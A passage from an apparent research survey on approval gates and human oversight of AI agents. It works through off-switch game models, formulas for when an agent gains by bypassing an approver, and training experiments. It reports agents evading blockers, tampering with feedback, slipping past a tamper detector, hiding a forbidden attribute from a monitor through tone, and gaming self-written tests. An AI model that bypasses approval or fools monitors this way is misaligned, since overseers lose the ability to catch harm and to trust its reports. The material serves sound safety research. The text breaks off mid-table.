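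Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the normal distribution and allowed the approver to err at different rates on good and bad actions. Their formula is easy to adapt to an approval gate. Let *G* be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and *L* the probability that it is harmful times the average harm. Let *c* be the approver's catch rate and *f* the share of good actions that the approver refuses. With a cost *k* for asking, which their model leaves out,

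acting yields *G* − *L*, and

asking yields (1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *c*)*L* − *k*.

An agent that would otherwise act gains *cL* − *fG* − *k* by asking, where *cL* is the harm that the person's refusals prevent, *fG* is the benefit they block, and *k* is the loss from asking itself.

### Questions that cost something

The original game has no *k*, and Freedman and Gleave (2022) argue in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* that this omission matters a great deal once an agent makes many decisions. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless, so the best policy is to take some uncertain actions without asking. They consider this acceptable if the robot still stops when someone tells it to.

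Freedman and Gleave also found a tradeoff between asking fewer questions and getting reliable answers. People judge long plans badly, so an agent has more reason to distrust the answer when it asks about a whole plan. Splitting the plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable but requires more questions. Repeated rounds add another problem, because a robot with 99 rounds left has a reason to ignore a shutdown order and propose something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this in their model because it lets the person refuse one action without ending the whole task, as most approval gates already do.

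In research on clarifying questions, the best policy depends strongly on the penalty for asking. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed at a task can act on its own diagnosis or first consult a person who is right 80% of the time. When the penalty is 1, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is more than 82% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. A penalty can also lead an agent to look for the answer itself. In one example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), where the agent can search for a missing requirement, the best policy is to ask at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, but only after six failed searches when it is 60.

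Some developers deliberately build this trade-off into their agents. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent compares the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands of the user. All three papers study requests for information, whereas a request for permission has to prevent enough harm to justify the effort it takes.

### When each side knows something the other does not

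An approver who reasons perfectly may still lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an agent with exactly the person's interests should then sometimes act alone, even if questions are free. In their example, an agent has some code that would delete files the person no longer wants. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

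| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average value is then 1. The two do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75.

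Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision with no loss. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. If the agent's request stated the type of code, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent would have no reason to skip asking. A fuller approval prompt can therefore remove a reason for the agent to act alone.

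Partial improvements in what the person can see have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent should always ask when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the agent should ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. An agent could therefore ask less often while decisions improve. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what the person wants, so a higher payoff with less deference could still be a bad outcome.

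Private information can also make a conscientious agent skip an approval step because it expects the approver to say yes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket. Its planned grasp is worth −840 on average with a failing bracket and +430 with a sound one. The floor operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grasp at +49 and would approve it if asked. Asking lowers the reward by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. If she understood a request as a warning, she would stop the grasp and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. The robot's reward includes all of the harm, and the failure comes from how the operator interprets a request.

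### The Oversight Game

Over a long task, the person also has to decide how closely to watch. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both decisions together. A trained agent, which stays unchanged, proposes an action at each step. A control layer on the agent's side then chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, without seeing that choice, the person chooses "trust" or "oversee".

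| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Person can correct the action or shut the agent down |

The person cannot stop an agent that plays (acts without asking). The model therefore describes an approval step that the agent can skip, unlike a payment that needs a signature.

Their main theorem is that if the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation without lowering its own expected total reward, the switch does not lower the person's either. The theorem assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that there is a single function Φ, shared by both players, that changes by exactly as much as a player's total whenever that player changes policy. Each player's total is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. The theorem also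 assumes that the person's remainder does not fall when the agent stops asking, which is called the ask-burden assumption. The proof is that the agent's total and Φ change by the same amount, so Φ does not fall if the agent's total does not. The person's total changes by that amount plus the change in the person's remainder, and since neither is negative, the person's total does not fall.

These conditions are demanding. The simplest way to meet them is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but then the theorem adds little, because whatever helps one helps the other by definition. Overman and Bayati offer a second arrangement, with separate rewards and a person who can only shut the agent down. It requires, among other things, that the person value the outcome of the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This requirement fails if the agent earns credit for finishing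 a job while the person loses a database. They also consider rewards that differ from a common one by at most κ per step. The person's loss can then reach 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version by training two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model. One was the agent and the other took the place of the human overseer, so no people took part. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of scenarios in which assistants use email, payment services and other tools. Harmful outcomes carried penalties of 18 to 50, and asking an overseer who was paying attention always prevented them. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer's choices closely matched this pattern. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to ask selectively when its reward includes a penalty for harm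 and the check never fails.

### One action, three approvers

Suppose an agent's proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05. In the notation above, *G* is 9.5 and *L* is 2, so acting yields 7.5. A perfect approver would allow every good action and refuse every harmful one, so asking would yield 9.5 − *k*.

Now suppose that the approver's catch rate is 13.6%, a figure for people approving coding agents' actions that a later section examines. The other 86.4% of the harm gets through, so asking yields 9.5 − 0.864 × 2 − *k*, or 7.772 − *k*. Asking is still worthwhile, but only if *k* is less than 0.272. If we assume the approver also refuses 3% of good actions, asking yields 9.215 − 1.728 − *k*, or 7.487 − *k*. Acting without asking yields 7.5, so the agent does better by not asking even if *k* is zero.

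The margin is so small that lowering the assumed 3% to 2.8% would make a free question just worth asking. The ratio of *G* to *L* is a more useful figure. It is 4.75, so a free question is worth asking only if the approver refuses harmful actions more than 4.75 times as often as good ones. The approver here refuses them about 4.5 times as often, so the question would become worth asking if the approver refused slightly fewer good actions or caught slightly more harmful ones.

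If the reward leaves out the −40, asking can't score higher than acting. Training can easily miss a harm, for instance when an automatic test checks that a program runs but not whether the agent deleted someone's files along the way. If the harmful action scores 0, *L* becomes 0 and acting yields 9.5. Asking yields (1 − *f*) × 9.5 − *k*, which cannot exceed 9.5 with any approver. If the harmful action counts as a finished job and scores +10, acting yields 10, and every harmful action the approver catches lowers the agent's score.

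| | Harm scores −40 | Harm scores 0 | Harm scores +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ask a perfect approver | 9.5 − *k* | 9.5 − *k* | 9.5 − *k* |
| Ask one who catches 13.6% | 7.772 − *k* | 9.5 − *k* | 9.932 − *k* |
| Ask one who catches 13.6% and refuses 3% of good actions | 7.487 − *k* | 9.215 − *k* | 9.647 − *k* |

In the last column, the perfect approver is worse for the agent than either of the careless ones. An agent that optimises this reward has a reason to avoid the approver or, if it can't, to favour one who misses things.

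The same change empties the Oversight Game's guarantee. The shared reward there deducts a penalty λ for each unsafe action, and smaller amounts for asking and overseeing. If λ is 0, only the costs remain, and the best joint policy is never to ask and never to oversee. The main theorem still holds, but the "person's value" it covers is the reward that omits the harm. Overman and Bayati calculate how large λ must be to make every optimal policy safe:

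λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η),

where η is the lowest probability of a violation under any unsafe policy. With both costs at 0.1, γ at 0.99 and η at 10%, λ must exceed 200. Their proof charges the full penalty whenever a violation happens, although discounting shrinks the penalty for a late one, so the true requirement could be higher.

### When a gate is friction

For an agent that could act without asking, and otherwise would, the gate is a net cost exactly when

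*cL* < *fG* + *k*.

Whatever is optimising the agent's reward gains by bypassing the approval step when the harm the approver is expected to stop, as that reward counts it, is smaller than the reward lost to mistaken refusals and to the asking itself. If the two are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer asking or bypassing. If the agent cannot bypass the step, its alternative to asking is to drop the action, and asking gives it more reward whenever (1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *c*)*L* is greater than *k*.

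The condition identifies the best choice for an agent that knows these quantities. A trained policy may never find that choice, and a learner that ignores blocking, such as Q-learning, leaves denials out of the comparison. *L* also depends on the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. Freedman and Gleave mention an assistant so convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream that it treats a request for chocolate as the user's mistake. The assistant's goal is the user's happiness, but it sees no harm that the user could prevent. For this reason, Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent should accept human correction even if its own code contains errors. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving the agent five separate objectives in strict order, with deference first and the task last, so that no amount of task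 reward can outweigh a reason to defer.

An agent can skip an approval step because the step is useless or because the agent's reward leaves out the harm. In the worked example, an agent whose reward includes the −40 for harm and one whose reward omits it both act without asking the approver who catches 13.6% and refuses 3%. An observer who saw only this behaviour could not tell the two agents apart. Tong's warehouse robot is like the first agent, since it skipped a question that would have changed nothing.

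With a better approver, the two agents' best choices differ. If the catch rate rises to 90% and the approver still refuses 3% of good actions, asking gains the first agent 1.515 − *k*, so it should ask whenever *k* is below about 1.5. The second agent still gains nothing by asking. Their best choices also differ with the original approver if the action is riskier. At a 25% chance of harm, acting is worth −2.5 to the first agent and asking is worth −1.365 at best, so it should drop the action. The second agent, whose reward counts the harm as 0, still expects 7.5 from going ahead. Improving the approver could therefore lead the first agent to ask again, while the second would need a different reward or an approval step that it cannot bypass.

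## Training experiments in which being stopped or asking changes the reward

An agent in training has to learn by trial how being stopped, or stopping to ask, affects its reward. Researchers first studied this in games, driving and robotics, with agents that a person could physically stop. Experiments on language models came later and mostly concern models asking questions.

### Blocking by hand in three Atari games

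In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic moves with safe ones. Each time this happened, the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. Atari has no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. After 4.5 hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

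One comparison agent had no oversight and caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Another lost its human blocker after the first phase and was then only penalized for catastrophes. In Pong the penalty exceeded the best possible score by 46 points, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them. The agents that faced both blocking and penalties caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and they still learned to play well.

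Saunders and colleagues attributed the persistent catastrophes in Pong to forgetting. Even after mastering the game, the blocked agent attempted a catastrophic move about once in 80 episodes. When they switched off further learning, attempts fell to about one in 330 episodes, and to none if the agent also always took its most likely action. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen rarely goes there again, and continued training can make it forget what it learned. The gate therefore had to stay in place even after the agent had apparently learned to avoid catastrophic moves.

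Road Runner went less well because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another way to do it. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because that position looked unlike most of the game. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for the agent with no oversight. The agent's way around the Blocker is an example of the policy incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe, in a game where the harm itself raises the score.

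The human labour was cheap only because the agent was a beginner. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, because a person has to watch more harmless moves for each bad one as the agent's behavior improves.

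*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changed what triggers the penalty. Its software predicts several steps ahead and replaces the agent's action if danger is likely. The penalty depends on how dangerous the software rates the agent's situation, whether or not it blocks an action. The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding a block if the software still rates the situation as dangerous, although it can still benefit from situations wrongly rated as safe. The method caused fewer catastrophes in simulated control tasks than an adapted version of the Atari scheme. The method also predicted further ahead and explored differently, so the new penalty may explain only part of the improvement.

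### Takeovers as a cost

In driving and robotics the supervisor usually takes control instead of refusing an action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a person at a steering wheel, ready to take over. The car received no reward for driving well. It learned to rate the person's actions above its own whenever the person took over, and it paid a cost at the first moment of each takeover:

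*C* = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's action).

The penalty is 0 if the two actions point the same way, 1 if at right angles and 2 if opposite. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person was in control for roughly 8,300 of them. On 50 new road layouts, with nobody supervising, the car reached its destination 83% of the time.

Two changes to the cost each reduced that figure to zero. Without any cost for takeovers, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. It had learned to make the person take over, because the person's driving counted as valuable. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it put off risky edits by asking questions. With a flat cost of 1 for every takeover, the car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to people reacting late, which means a flat cost often punishes a correct move that the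 car makes just after its mistake. The cosine cost is small in that case, since the person would be doing much the same thing. They ran each variant only once because human time was limited, so nobody knows how often these failures would recur.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) made human takeovers the only source of reward. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, whereas a car that avoids takeovers should learn to stay out of such situations.

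In most of their tests, Luo and colleagues used a program as the supervisor. It usually stepped in when it judged its own action better than the agent's by more than a margin δ. On a simulated walking task, the agent reached 103% of the reference score, though the supervisor could reach only about 20%. When the supervisor stepped in at random, the agent reached 19%. The agent therefore learned mostly from when the supervisor took over. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate.

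They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the supervisor's own actions, shortfall of the supervisor's standard) + δε/(1 − γ).

The supervisor's standard is the policy they have in mind when judging the agent, which may be better than anything they could do themselves. ε measures how often the agent departs from these two policies, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so a supervisor who tolerates small errors may end up with a much worse policy.

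### Better behaviour or fewer triggers

Takeovers became rarer during training in both the driving and the robot experiments. This can happen because the agent stops making mistakes or because it makes mistakes the supervisor doesn't notice, and the reward is the same in both cases. A car that stays still may also trigger few takeovers.

In these experiments, most of the fall probably came from better behaviour. Li and colleagues tested their car without a supervisor, and Luo and colleagues scored their simulated agents with a measure that training never used. Mistakes are also easy to see in both kinds of task, because a badly driven car leaves the road within seconds and a peg either fits or doesn't. When Luo and colleagues made the simulated supervisor a worse judge, the trained agents also became worse.

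An approver often has less information, since it may take a month for anyone to miss a deleted file. A falling denial rate is therefore reassuring only if someone checks the outcomes separately.

### Paying language models to ask

Language-model agents often ask too few questions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed several facts from each or made them unclear. The agent can recover these facts by asking another language model that plays a person. To train an agent on such tasks, they gave it a reward of +0.3 for a question about a missing fact and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found, from 0 to 1, so an agent that never asked would earn nothing.

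Suppose a task has four missing facts. An agent that finds all four but wastes two questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Each useful question adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward of 1, or 0.55 in total. The reward therefore favours asking quite strongly. A question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of being useful, because 0.55*p* then exceeds 0.1(1 − *p*).

After training on 120 tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model found more of the missing facts, wasted a smaller share of its questions and completed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The model was not rewarded for completing tasks, but Trinh and colleagues had kept only tasks that models could almost never complete without asking, so better questions were bound to help.

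Sun and colleagues put more weight on the price of asking. Besides the deductions of 0.1 and 0.5 for questions that were unanswerable or laborious, they gave a bonus of 0.05 if every question was easy for the user. In preliminary runs they tried these terms separately:

| Reward for questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
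| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions and 70% of the good ones. A small bonus restored some of the good ones. But the agent may not have needed all the questions it stopped asking. In the main experiment, agents trained without the penalties and bonus asked more laborious questions and scored slightly lower on the programming task (53.4 compared with 56.3).

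The training formula raises any negative total to zero, so penalties for bad questions matter only when the agent has some reward to lose. An attempt that gets nothing right scores the same after one bad question as after five. Sun and colleagues also trained with simulated users who had different preferences, including one who disliked all questions. Asking that user anything lost the agent a full point, as much as a perfect answer could earn. That penalty may be reasonable for questions about formatting, but it would be a poor way to handle a user who is tired of permission prompts.

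Sun and colleagues also compared the trained agent with other agents in 300 sessions with 33 participants. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version of the same model. They also found more of its questions laborious than of the other agents', which Sun and colleagues partly attribute to the simulated user's poor estimates of effort.

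### When to ask and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which are ambiguous. The reward for an attempt is

accuracy of the answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + asking bonus.

Information gain is how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward. The asking bonus is +0.30 for asking about an ambiguous query, −0.30 for not asking about one, −0.30 for asking about a clear query, and 0 for answering a clear query directly.

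Before this training the model never asked. The results afterwards depended mostly on the bonus:

| Parts of the reward used | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No asking bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Answer accuracy only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Rewarding correct answers did little to teach the model to ask, even though asking led to better answers. This may be partly because a model that almost never asks produces few successful questions for training to reinforce. Without the bonus, the model's questions also failed about twice as often. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then answered it without waiting for the user.

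The bonus also led the model to ask unnecessary questions. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test, the fully trained model asks usefully on 14% of all queries and needlessly on 22%, so about three in five of its questions are unnecessary. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Interruption budgets

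Developers can also limit questions without retraining the agent. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight finished models on customer-service tasks with simulated users and allowed each model one, two or three questions per task. They measured the burden on the user as

sum over questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability),

where both extra terms run from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the agent could have looked up the answer or didn't need it. A perfectly clear question with an avoidability of 0.8 therefore costs 1.8. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time.

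| Questions allowed | Cut in user-attention cost | Reward lost, in points | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With these budgets, the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. These percentages overstate how well the budgets worked, because the models earned most of the reward without asking anything. Questions added only about 14 of the 49 points, and limiting the models to one question lost half of that gain. Telling the models to ask sparingly, with no fixed limit, reduced the burden of asking by just 16%.

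The models differed greatly in how well they used their questions. On telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that ask better questions should be allowed to ask more of them.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

All the language-model work above concerns requests for information, and none of these rewards counts the harm that a refusal of permission would prevent.

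Suppose an agent trained with one of these rewards asks, "May I delete these files?" In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, the simulated person would find no missing fact that matches the request, so the agent would lose 0.1. Sun and colleagues' simulated user would probably find no answer in the original instructions, in which case the agent would also lose at least 0.1. Under CIGAsk, a "yes" would barely change the probability of the correct answer, so the information gain would be close to zero. If the instructions were clear, the agent would lose another 0.30 for asking. Nobody designed these rewards for permission requests, but a developer who used them to train a general-purpose agent could unintentionally teach it not to ask for permission.

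Zhang and colleagues partly separate the two. Confirmations that the shop's or airline's rules require don't count towards the budget, but those the agent seeks on its own initiative do. Once the budget is used up, the software blocks such requests and the agent carries on without confirmation. That is sensible for a question about shoe sizes, but it removes the only check when the agent has noticed a danger that the rules don't cover.

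Training an agent to ask for information might still make it more willing to ask permission, but none of these experiments tested this. Trinh and colleagues did find that skill in asking for information carried over between two kinds of task. Overman and Bayati's model learned to defer at risky steps, but its reward penalized harm.

No published experiment appears to have trained matched language-model agents with and without a gate that catches harmful actions. The Atari experiment comes closest, with one agent facing both blocking and penalties, one mostly penalties alone, and one neither. The agent facing both learned faster and scored higher than the one facing mostly penalties, so blocking did not impair learning in those games. Saunders and colleagues did not include an agent that was blocked without a penalty. That agent's situation would be the most like an ordinary approval gate,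 where a denial stops the action and the agent loses only the work it can no longer finish.

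## Training experiments in which approval is the reward

Most of those experiments rewarded an agent for something other than approval, such as scoring points in a game or finding missing facts, with a block or a question raising or lowering the total. When approval is itself the reward, an agent has less reason to avoid the approver, because an action that nobody approves earns nothing. But it has more reason to seek approval that its proposal doesn't deserve. How easily it can win undeserved approval depends partly on when the approver gives the score.

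### Scoring a proposal and scoring its result

Suppose the office manager scores the shopping agent's actions by looking at a spending report that the agent can edit. With accurate information, she would give an honest purchase 8 points and an edit to the report 2. But once the agent has edited the report, she gives 10 extra points to whatever she scores next. If she scores each action after the agent takes it, the honest purchase gets 8 points and the edit gets 12, whereas if she scores the edit beforehand, the report is still accurate and the edit gets 2.

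Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this the tampering problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They write δ(*s*, *a*) for the person's true approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and *c*(*s*′) for the distortion in the situation *s*′ that the action leads to. Scoring an action after it is taken trains the agent to maximise δ(*s*, *a*) plus the average of *c*(*s*′), while scoring it beforehand trains it to maximise only δ(*s*, *a*).

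Uesato and colleagues also describe a system much like an approval gate. The agent sends a text description of its next action, and the action runs only after a person has scored it. The designer can add a rule that the agent does nothing if the score is too low. They consider this impractical for training and look for a method that gives similar protection without making the agent wait.

Scoring an action before it runs protects only that action's score. An edit that tampers with the scoring can still raise the scores of later proposals, and training will reinforce the tampering if it credits the edit with those scores. Uesato and colleagues therefore credit each action only with its own approval, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.

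### Decoupled approval

Their method separates the action that runs from the action that the person scores:

1. In situation *s*, the software draws two actions independently from the agent's policy: *a*, to carry out, and *k*, to ask about.
2. The agent carries out *a*, which may distort the scores.
3. The person scores *k*, and the agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′).
4. Training adjusts the probability of *k* according to that score.

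Suppose the shopping agent chooses the honest purchase half the time and the edit half the time. Whichever action the manager scores, there is a 50% chance that the agent has just edited the report, so tampering raises the average score of both actions by 5 points. The honest purchase averages 13 and the edit 7. This 6-point gap is the same as it would be without tampering, so training favours the honest purchase. Uesato and colleagues prove that the distortion cancels in this way on average for policy-gradient training. Their Q-learning version needs a further correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and without it the algorithm can converge on tampering.

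Both versions were tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can finish with a large apple worth 10. The feedback that the agent learns from is stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can raise its score by pushing a block. A neural network trained on the true rewards replaced the human approver, and it was not designed to punish tampering.

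| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
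| Ordinary, with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing long-run reward with short-sighted approval. The short-sighted agents still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they did not go looking for one. Adding decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The best decoupled agent earned about 7% less than the agent with secure rewards. Each figure averages only two training runs, and a human approver would be less accurate than this network.

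When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on an agent that had never faced it in training, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained with the penalty learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling works in theory only if tampering raises every score equally. If one supplier sends the manager a gift with each order, and the gifts make her score that supplier's orders more generously, then buying from the supplier raises her approval of doing so, and the distortion no longer cancels. The method also requires people to judge actions that never run, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder. An approval gate avoids this difficulty because the person judges the action that is about to run. It gives the same protection against tampering, as long as training uses only the answer given at the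 gate and credits it only to that proposal.

### MONA: one step at a time

A developer who trains an agent on long tasks usually credits early steps with later rewards so that the agent learns to plan. Suppose the shopping agent first writes the office's criteria for a good chair and then buys chairs that the manager scores against those criteria. Vague criteria may look acceptable by themselves, but writing them makes a high score easy to get later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high reward.

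MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA picks it for

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Writing the criteria earns whatever the manager thinks of the criteria. The score for the chairs has no effect on that step, so vague criteria bring no extra reward.

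Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of influence diagram as Langlois and Everitt to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad action look good to the person rating it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program. Another model scored the tests on whether they were correct but not on how well they covered the problem, and the program's score depended on passing them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then wrote programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good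 tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones. The result held across ten runs of each method, though the researchers had first told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise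 identical English teacher more doubtfully, and then rejecting the English one. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still concealed it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

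The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole for a reward of 1. The episode ends when a camera detects this, so an agent that first blocks the camera can earn the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

In these environments, agents trained with MONA missed out only on reward that the designers did not want them to earn. The loss should be larger where an agent could find a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Noise in the approval also caused problems in the grid, because the agent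 then needed a longer planning horizon to do the job at all, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, since developers can still find and correct most reward hacking.

### Approval that looks at outcomes, and approval that is learned

MONA depends on the overseer judging whether a step seems good without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested removing this condition in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model finish each application and using the score of its decision as the approval for the rewriting step. The hidden signals came back because a doubtful tone also influenced the frozen copy.

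They rank ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on what actually happens. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In the version they expect to be the right choice most often, the overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. In the version that depends most on what happens, the overseer watches the whole task and rewards each step for the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

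A click at an approval gate is near the safe end, because the person clicks before the action runs. The signal Cursor uses for Composer is closer to the other end, because users respond to work the model has already done. Outcomes provide information that a hurried approval lacks, such as whether the buyer later returned the chairs. Training on outcomes corrects for careless approvals, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence what the buyer sees later.

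MONA does not help when a single action, such as a persuasive permission request, wins undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make undeserved approval more likely. But most approval prompts contain some explanation, and the approver may be unable to judge the action without one.

Paying a person to judge every step in training would be too expensive for most developers, so in practice a model would have to predict the person's judgement. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the grid with the camera. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheat, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

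| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
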